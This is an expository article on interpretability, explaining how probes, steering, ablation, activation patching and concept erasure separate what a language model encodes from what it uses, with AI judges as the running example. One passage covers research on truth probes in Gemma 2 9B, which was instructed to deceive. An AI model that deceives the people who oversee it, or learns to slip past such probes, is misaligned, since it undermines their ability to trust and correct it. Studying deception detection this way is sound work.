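# Encoding and Using an Evaluative Concept: What Interpretability Shows About How Language Models Judge

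## What it means for a model to encode a concept, and what it means to use it

Language models increasingly act as judges, meaning that they evaluate text, usually text that another model wrote. A judge might take in an essay and output a score, or take in two answers and output the letter of the one it judges better. Developers use these verdicts to compare systems and to train new ones. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside a model, can help explain how a judge reaches its verdict. As a model runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often use them to predict how good people will find a text or whether a statement is true. When such a prediction succeeds, the model *encodes* the concept being predicted, such as quality or truth. Whether the model also *uses* the concept, meaning that the encoded information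 affects its verdict, is a separate and harder question.

Suppose a language model is judging two answers to a question. One is short and does what the question asked. The other is long, well formatted and beside the point, and the judge picks it. A researcher then records the judge's activations on several hundred other pairs and trains a small classifier to predict from them which answer people preferred. When the researcher applies the classifier to the original pair, it picks the short answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found this pattern in *Opening LLM Judges*, a study of 64 open-weight evaluators.

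The classifier's accuracy cannot distinguish between several explanations of the judge's wrong verdict, so it does not establish that the judge identified the right answer and then gave the wrong one. Perhaps the classifier learned that the shorter answer tends to win in this collection, in which case it detected length, not quality. Perhaps the activations do encode quality, but no later step of the computation depends on it. Or perhaps later steps do depend on quality, which counted in favour of the shorter answer but was outweighed by length. In that case, the judge used the concept and still got the verdict wrong.

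### The instruments

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it: attention modules bring in information from other positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving aside a normalisation step, as

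h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k)

so that the state after layer ℓ is the embedding of the input plus everything that the layers so far have written. At the last position the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the verdict is the token that wins, "A" or "7". Since all these contributions add up in one space, researchers look for concepts as directions: unit vectors u for which the projection u·h is large when the concept is present and small when it is absent. Many concepts fit this picture roughly. Others do not, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

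A probe is a small classifier or regression, most often a linear one, ŷ = w·h + c. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, collects its activations h on labelled examples, and fits w and c. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations are sufficient to predict the label. To check for memorisation, researchers fit the same kind of probe to random labels (a control task) and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. The difference is the probe's selectivity. The input determines the activations of a deterministic model, so, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, the activations contain no information that was not already in the text. A sufficiently powerful probe on the raw text could recover the concept too. Even a perfect linear probe therefore shows only that the layers have arranged the information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

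Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need labels for a concept the researcher already has in mind. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z that keeps most entries at zero. Each entry of z is a feature. People name features by looking at the text on which they are most active, so the names are interpretations. The approximation also loses part of the original activation.

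Unlike those two tools, steering, ablation and activation patching intervene on the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h → h + αu, and the later layers compute from the result. A common choice for u is the difference between the average activations on two sorts of input. Ablation sets a component to zero or to its average value, or removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction, h → h − (u·h)u. Activation patching swaps in activations that the model computed on another input. For example, a researcher can save the activations at one layer while the model reads a good essay, copy them into a run on a poor essay, and observe the score. All three methods treat the network as a causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes intervening on such a model as setting some nodes to chosen values and propagating the effects forwards.

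### Three claims

With these tools, we can state what the opening example leaves open by separating three claims. *Decodability*, or encoding, means that the concept can be predicted from the activations. *Causal influence* means that changing the activations along a direction, or in a component, changes the output. *Causal use* means that when the model runs normally, its judgement depends on the representation because of the concept it carries. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate the same three claims and leave the third open for their own judges.

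Researchers regularly find information that they can decode from a model's activations but that doesn't influence its output. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, gave Gemma 3 4B short scenarios in which a gain or loss was either still on paper or already settled, a difference that affects how much risk people take next. From 756 matched pairs, they computed a direction at layer 18 that separated the two kinds of scenario, including in new scenarios written by another model. They then added the direction, at strengths from −50 to +150, while Gemma chose a wager. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. This is only limited evidence that Gemma doesn't use the distinction, because they intervened at one layer and only at the last token. A closely related direction also had little effect when they asked Gemma outright whether the outcome was settled,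 raising the share of "settled" answers from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent. Since that direction hardly changed answers about the distinction it encodes, they may have intervened in the wrong place.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and things and about invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). From the fifth layer on, a linear probe told the two apart without error. Yet when they steered the model along the difference between the two classes' average activations, which separated the classes just as well, it refused less often and fabricated more. A direction they built from typical refusal words did produce refusals, but it detected invented entities poorly. They also found two directions that detected well but were almost at right angles to each other (cosine 0.11). So a concept may have many directions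 that predict it well rather than a single one. The gap between detection and control also varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered category relations linearly in four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it found often controlled the model's predicted words only weakly.

The same separation appears during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed twelve lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts through the training of two small models. Probe performance usually climbed throughout. The sensitivity of the model's prediction loss to the probed subspaces, measured against a control, peaked early and then declined for several concepts, and rose again later for others. This sensitivity does not establish that a model uses a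 concept in a judgement, but probe performance is a poor proxy for either sensitivity or use, because it can keep rising while sensitivity falls.

Steering along a direction can change a model's output even if the model does not ordinarily use that direction, which is easier to overlook. Adding a large enough multiple of the direction that promotes the token "A" will make any judge output "A", whatever it ordinarily bases its judgments on, so the result confirms only that the output layer works. More generally, steering can produce activations that no real text would produce, and later layers may not process these as they would process an essay. Ablation has the opposite weakness, since it can miss information that the model does use. If the model encodes the concept twice, removing one copy may change nothing, so Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not show that the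 information is unused.

### Testing for use

Statisticians who study medical treatments face a similar problem. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches may affect the disease too. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to estimate how much of an input's effect on a language model's output comes through a given neuron or attention head.

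Let x be an input and x′ the same input altered in the concept at issue: a poor essay, say, and an improved version of it. Let z(x) be the value that the representation takes on x, and let Y(x, z) be the output when the model runs on x with the representation held at z. Then

total effect = Y(x′, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

The total effect is the amount by which the score rises when the essay improves, and anyone can observe it without looking inside the model. To measure the indirect effect, we run the model on the poor essay but use activation patching to give the representation, z, the value it would have had on the good one. If the score rises by nearly as much as before, the improvement affects the score mainly through z.

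In an example from Vig and colleagues, the input is "The nurse said that", and Y is the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. (They express effects relative to the starting ratio, whereas the formulas above use plain differences.) To find how much of that change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to its value under "man". On another set of sentences about gender and occupation, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all of them.

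The reverse test starts from the other end. It keeps the altered input and restores the old value of the representation:

Y(x′, z(x′)) − Y(x′, z(x))

This is how much of the improvement disappears when z alone does not reflect it. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) defines its indirect effect this way. The two versions can disagree. Suppose two components both carry information about quality, and the score follows whichever is higher. Raising one component on the poor essay produces the whole improvement, but lowering one on the good essay does nothing, because the other is still high. If the score follows the lower of the two, the results are reversed. A researcher who runs only one version may therefore miss a component that matters, or credit a component with an effect that would have occurred without it.

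*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) gives the total effect as the indirect effect plus a direct effect measured with z already at its new value, Y(x′, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x′)). The two effects add up to the total because the Y(x, z(x′)) terms cancel. If both effects are instead measured from the original input, their sum can differ from the total when z interacts with the rest of the computation. Vig and colleagues found the sum close to the total in their case, and called this surprising for a nonlinear model.

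The test comes closer than steering to showing that the model uses the concept, because it sets z to a value the model itself computes on real text and because x and x′ are supposed to differ in the concept, though either condition can fail.

### A judge with two numbers inside

Suppose a judge's state on each essay is a pair of numbers, h = (a, b), and both numbers equal the essay's quality, from −1 for poor to 1 for good, in all the essays at hand. The judge computes its score from b alone, as Y = 5 + 2b.

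A probe on a alone is perfect, since a is the quality. Ablating a changes nothing: set it to zero on a good essay and the score is still 7. Patching gives these results:

| Run | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor essay | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Good essay | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Poor essay with a from the good one | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Poor essay with b from the good one | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| Good essay with a from the poor one | −1 | 1 | 7 |
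| Good essay with b from the poor one | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The total effect is 4 points. With z = a, the indirect effect is 3 − 3 = 0, and the reverse test also gives 0. With z = b, the indirect effect is the full 4 points, and restoring the old b removes all 4. The judge therefore encodes quality in both a and b but uses only b.

A linear probe fitted to both coordinates has the form ŷ = w₁a + w₂b. Because a and b never differ, every pair of weights that sums to 1 predicts perfectly, so the data alone don't determine the weights. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, favours equal weights because they give the smallest w₁² + w₂² among these pairs. The probe's direction is therefore (1, 1)/√2. Steering the poor essay along it with α = 2√2 moves the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and raises the score from 3 to 7. The change in b causes the whole increase. Ablating the direction also works,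 setting every essay's state to (0, 0) and every score to 5. Even the mediation test returns the full 4 points if the researcher picks the projection on this direction as z, because the test can't separate the components within z. These results correctly show that the direction contains something the judge uses, but they don't reveal that a has no effect on the score.

A difference in scale widens the angle between the probe's direction and the b axis. Let a be ten times as large as before, so that an essay of quality q has the state (10q, q). The regularised probe puts most of its weight where the signal is strongest, so its direction becomes (10, 1)/√101, about 84 degrees from the b axis. A push along this direction must be about ten times as long as a push along b to move the score equally far. Galeone and colleagues measured a similar angle, about 83 degrees, between a detecting direction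 and the refusal direction. They trace their gap to the way the model maps its final state to words, so the toy judge doesn't explain their result, but it shows that a difference in scale can produce a similarly wide angle.

Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may work through unintended pathways, and a small change to the example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a carries quality as before, but b is 0 for every essay. The judge now reads nothing that carries quality, so every essay scores 5. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 from a good essay, (1, 0), into a poor one, (−1, 0), changes the state to (0, 1) and the score to 7. The patch has turned a difference in a, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in b, which does. An ordinary probe would not find this direction, because b never varies, but a search for the direction whose patch moves the score most would find exactly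 this one. The problem can be detected from the total effect, which is zero.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) came close to the two-number case in a real network, where the coordinates are not labelled. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to deceive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. They then took an existing linear probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to split its direction into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly each affected the model's leaning towards "True". Two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe-only features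 affected the probe's own output about five times as much as the shared ones did, which is how *a* behaves in the example.

Part of the contrast comes from how they picked the shared features, which they chose for their estimated effect on the same output they then measured. The contrast shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested the ablation on the other half. In one count, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way, so the ablation removed support for "True" and did not make the answers more honest.

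### Why quality is harder than grammar

The test for use is easier to set up for grammar than for quality. Annotators agree on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and a writer can change "key" to "keys" so that x and x′ differ in number and little else. Annotators don't agree in the same way on how good a text is, and it is hard to change a text's quality without changing much else about it.

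People disagree about how good an answer is. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, Mukherjee and Sitaram put the agreement between one person and another at 64.6 per cent. A probe trained on such labels learns a blend of several people's standards, while the judge may well apply a standard of its own. So even if the judge's verdict does not depend on the probe's direction, it could still depend on some other representation of how good the answer is. Researchers could instead train the probe on the judge's own verdicts, but close to the last layer the activations have to encode the verdict because the model is about to output it. Decoding the verdict there reveals little about how the model reached it.

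Quality also correlates with properties that are much easier to compute. A classifier given only the lengths of the answers matched 80 per cent of the human labels on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark on which the worse answer looks better on the surface, and 96 per cent on RewardBench 2. A probe could do as well on those sets even if the representations it reads contained no information about quality. Style and topic can also be confounds. If a model tends to choose mathematics problems over other tasks, a direction that represents "this is a mathematics problem" will predict its choices without representing anything as better or worse. For this reason, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluative from descriptive representations and compares its probe with one trained on a separate text encoder.

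The mediation test has the same difficulty, because somebody has to write x′. An improved essay is usually longer, better organised and more formal than the original, and any of these changes may be what passes through z. In the two-number judge, let a now be quality and b be length, and suppose that the two always coincide in the available essays. A probe on b predicts the quality labels perfectly. Ablating b flattens the scores, patching b carries all 4 points of the total effect, and the reverse test removes them. By every measure so far, b is a representation of quality that the judge uses, but the scores actually depend on length. Detecting this requires an essay that is long and poor, with a = −1 and b = 1, which the judge scores at 7.

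## Removing a grammatical property to see whether the model needs it

Researchers first measured the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses in papers from 2019 and 2020, which tested grammatical properties. They studied small networks, such as ELMo and BERT, that newer models have long since replaced, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The methods and controls still matter because most later tests of whether a model uses a concept are based on them.

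### What a probe can learn by itself

*The Grammar of Transformers*, a 2026 review, covers 147 studies that used probes to look for syntactic knowledge in language models. An early worry about such results was that the probe might learn to label grammar itself rather than read it from the model's activations. For example, the word "the" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe that recognises the word can output the right part of speech even if the activations contain nothing about grammar.

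*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. Each distinct word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it keeps every time it occurs. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help on this task, because the probe has to identify each word and memorise its arbitrary tag.

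A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, which uses random tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on real tags, 97.3 per cent, but 92.8 per cent on random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy on real tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

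Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but clearly less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input.

The same observation points to a weakness in the control. If some activations make words easier to recognise than others do, the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem with a probe built from prompts, which looked unselective because it scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still used. Wang and colleagues subtract one control score from their measure of decodability and another from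 their measure of the loss's sensitivity.

Even a perfectly selective probe leaves the main question open, since later layers may ignore what it finds.

### A property the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed that question by changing the training data. Their networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help a network choose an answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both for tense on other sentences, half in the past and half in the present.

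The probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time on the first network and 82.9 per cent on the second. These figures are for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence; the other designs gave similar results. Accuracy was also similar across the two networks for whether the subject was singular or plural, at 78.8 and 79.5 per cent.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the input vectors that represent individual words, which the networks had inherited from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and used the full training set, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But some of the information had another source, since the past-tense network still yielded 63.1 per cent with random embeddings, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

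Ravichander and colleagues isolated the effect with an artificial task. The "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and one implied the other if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it in the network's representation well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when they made the representation smaller, which suggests that a network with more capacity than it needs keeps information irrelevant to its task.

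These experiments show that a probe can find a property the task gave the network no reason to use, but not that the network's answers are independent of it. A network trained only on the past tense might respond to the present tense in any way, because nothing in its training penalised that. Testing whether the answers depend on the property requires changing it inside the network and checking whether the output changes.

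### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses part of speech to predict words. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, and its vectors have 768 entries. If it uses part of speech, deleting that information from its activations should make its predictions worse.

The procedure begins with an ordinary linear probe, trained on the activations of 100,000 words to predict the property. Let W be the matrix of its weights, with one row per class. The probe depends on an activation vector h only through Wh, so the vectors that it cannot tell from zero are those with Wh = 0, called the null space of W. The next step projects every activation onto this space:

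h → Ph, where P = I − W⁺W

Here I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, which satisfies WW⁺W = W. So WPh = Wh − Wh = 0, and the probe now gives every word the same output. When W has a single row, the formula reduces to ablating one direction.

One projection is seldom enough, because the activations may encode the property in more than one direction. In the judge that encoded quality in both a and b, projecting out the direction found by a probe that read only a would leave b unchanged. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a new probe on what remains, project again, and repeat until the latest probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

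They then pass the cleaned activations to BERT's unchanged output layer and count how many words it still predicts correctly. Because deleting any directions may reduce accuracy, they also delete the same number of random ones, and they require the targeted deletion to reduce accuracy more than the random one before concluding that BERT uses the property.

With the words visible in the input, BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94 per cent. After deletion at the final layer it was as follows:

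| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy, property deleted (%) | Word accuracy, random directions deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
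| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

By this test, BERT needs coarse part of speech, since deleting it lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions. Deleting information about where phrases start did not harm BERT's predictions, even though a probe could identify phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from deletion was about 0.09 in absolute value (p = 0.87).

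This last figure became the paper's best-known result, but it is weaker than it looks. With six items, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant at the usual level, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. BERT's accuracy losses also put the properties in exactly the same order as the number of directions deleted, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a correlation, but it holds only for the final layer. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting phrase boundaries from some middle layers lowered its accuracy, so it may use them early and then retain them without using them.

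The errors after deletion look like grammatical errors. In the tests on hidden words, deleting information about coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on determiners from 82 to 17 per cent, but accuracy on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

### What deletion takes and what it leaves

Deletion may remove more than the intended property. The probes in the loop can use any feature that correlates with the label, such as a word's position in the sentence, and the projection then removes that feature too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe put weight on features other than the concept even in a setting made as favourable as possible to a clean probe. Elazar and colleagues had already checked for this problem with a second control, in which they gave the correct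 labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 74 per cent for syntactic relations, so the deletion had removed more than the relations.

The projection may also remove too little, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points, because those layers had recovered most of the property from the remaining information.

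A third difficulty is that deletion, like steering, can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Removing up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions gives the output layer vectors very different from those it was trained on, and it may fail on them for reasons unrelated to syntax. The random control should reveal this, but when random deletion already lowers accuracy to 12 per cent, targeted deletion can't lower it much further.

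Later methods deal with this third problem by deleting far less. *LEACE* (2023) starts from a theorem that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. The "if" direction follows from convexity. The average loss over a class is never below the loss at the average prediction, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the class's average activation. So if all the classes share the same average, constantly guessing the prediction at that average does at least as well as the predictor.

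To erase a concept from linear view it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal, and the averages of k classes differ along at most k − 1 directions. Among all the ways of doing this with a matrix and a constant shift, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean square:

r(h) = h − A⁺QA(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix A rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, Q picks out the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the label, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a set of 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of INLP removed 360.

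Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the original experiment with both methods and with mean projection, a simpler technique that projects out the difference between each class's average and the average of the rest. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after deleting the property and then, for comparison, after deleting random directions. Accuracy before any deletion is again 94.1 per cent.

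| Method | Syntactic relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this rerun, INLP needed more directions than before, and for two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the property. By the paper's own standard, those two results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. With the gentler methods, random deletion barely lowers accuracy while deleting the property still lowers it somewhat, so the case that BERT uses grammar gets stronger. But the effects are much smaller. Syntactic relations seemed to account for 87 points of accuracy before, and account for about 7 under LEACE.

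Because LEACE does so little damage, researchers can apply it at every layer of a larger model in turn. In Meta's LLaMA 30B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. A less precise eraser raised the loss to 3.16, which would have made the model seem far more dependent on grammar.

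The other two objections still partly hold. Suppose that one entry of the activations is 0 for every noun, and −1 or 1 equally often for verbs. The averages are equal, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but the square of the entry separates the two classes perfectly, and the MLP in the next layer could well compute something similar. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also still be informative when the averages are equal, if it is judged by how well it ranks examples, since the theorem concerns expected loss. For properties that go together, a later method called SPLINCE erases one label while keeping the activations' covariance with another. A researcher who wanted to erase quality from a judge could try to protect length this way, but would have to know beforehand that length needed protecting.

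In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) handle correlated properties with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from the properties instead of the properties from the activations. They fit one regression on all the properties, refit it without one set, and take the rise in unexplained variance as that set's own contribution. In BERT, dropping the syntactic properties raised the unexplained variance even when the regression still included the words' meanings. BERT's activations therefore encode some syntax beyond what the individual words supply.

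The method also shows that probe accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much of a model's activations a property explains. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3 per cent, yet the speech sounds explained more of the activations. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational, and a property that explains a large share of the variance may still go unused by the model, just as an easily decoded one may. When the toy judge's state was (10q, q), nearly all the variance lay in the first number, but the score depended only on the second.

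### The same gap in 2026

Some recent experiments use tasks simple enough that the researchers know what the model has to compute. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, as in "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth. On the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by about 1.

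The model probably uses depth on the way to its answer, even though the deletion test showed no effect. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors from which the layer computes its attention, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where that attention goes. They found a similar pattern on a toy version of subject–verb agreement, where blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. All these models have a single attention head per layer, and a larger model might well distribute this computation more widely.

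Larger models also show a dissociation between encoding a property and using it, on subjects other than grammar. Tiwari and colleagues studied the truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. When they chose features to ablate by how active they were as well as by their place in the probe, the share of answers that ablation flipped rose from 6.1 to 17.6 per cent.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* makes the broadest comparison. It studies facts such as Tokyo being in Japan and Japan being in Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues use a linear map to approximate how the model gets from its activation for "Tokyo" at one layer to its activation for "Japan" at a later one. Inverting the map gives each parent category a direction in the space of its members' activations. The decoding score is the share of unseen members whose activation points most strongly along the right parent's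 direction. For the causal score, they subtract the true parent's direction from the activation, add another parent's, and count how often the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, decoding | Llama 3.2 3B, causal | Qwen3 14B, decoding | Qwen3 14B, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
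| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the two models differ by 10 points in decoding and by 53 in causal effect, a gap that could not be predicted from the decoding scores alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions succeeded in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same length, so they are not arbitrary.

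The low scores for Qwen3 14B don't show that it makes no use of the category relations. Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly, so something in Qwen must carry the fact that a dolphin is a cetacean through to its answer. The attempt to find and control that information with these directions failed. The test is also demanding, since it has to steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas amnesic probing only has to stop it from giving the right one.

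A direction that is good enough for decoding can also be too general for control. When Sakata and colleagues fitted one map for all five domains in Llama 3.1 8B, the decoding score fell only from 0.75 to 0.66, but the causal score fell from 0.56 to 0.36. Maps fitted on one domain often decoded another fairly well but rarely steered the model there.

Their last experiment helps show whether the model uses the edited information or the edit merely pushes its output. They edited only the direct parent of a place and then asked Llama about the levels above it. After an edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa to Asia as its continent. Over all the places where every level should have changed, the parent changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 and the continent in 63. Since the higher levels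 changed more often than the parent, the model cannot simply be inferring them from the parent, and some of the effect may come from a general shift towards the other part of the world.

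## Sentiment, the first evaluative concept traced from encoding to use

Sentiment is whether a writer is for or against the thing described. It is evaluative, like quality, but people mostly agree about it, as they do about grammar, and a writer can often reverse it by changing a single word. A model that labels a review "positive" is reporting the reviewer's judgement rather than making its own, so findings about sentiment apply only partly to models that act as judges. Still, sentiment was the first evaluative concept that researchers traced from a model's activations to its answer.

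### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. Recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers, process text in order and keep one running state, which in this network had 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the final state, it relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

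Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews while they held the sentiment unit at a fixed value. At 1, it wrote praise, such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it wrote mostly complaints, though some still contained favourable sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published samples but did not count how often the reviews had the intended sentiment. Holding a unit at an extreme value is a kind of steering, so the experiment shows causal influence but doesn't establish causal use.

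Other units also encode sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, withheld the sentiment neuron from a classifier and found that its accuracy hardly changed and sometimes improved. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron. They tested what a classifier can extract from the network's state, but not how the network's own predictions would change without the unit.

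Even a test on the network's own predictions can mislead if it removes one unit at a time. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons. Removing any one of them barely changed the model's prediction (a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07), but removing two particular neurons together raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a small network in which deleting one unit that distinguished function words from content words made almost no difference. Deleting the corresponding direction, which removed that information from all the units at once, had 148 times the effect of deleting a random direction.

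### Five methods and one direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. They began with template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", where the adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective.

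Four of their methods use only these activations. They took the difference between the average positive and average negative activation, the weights of a linear probe, the axis of greatest variation (principal component analysis), and the line between two clusters that an algorithm found without labels (K-means). The fifth method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) had introduced. DAS adjusts a direction u by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as if the sentiment had changed. To patch along u from an activation h′ into an activation h, one computes

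h → h + (u·h′ − u·h)u

which gives h the value that h′ has along u and leaves everything at right angles to u as it was.

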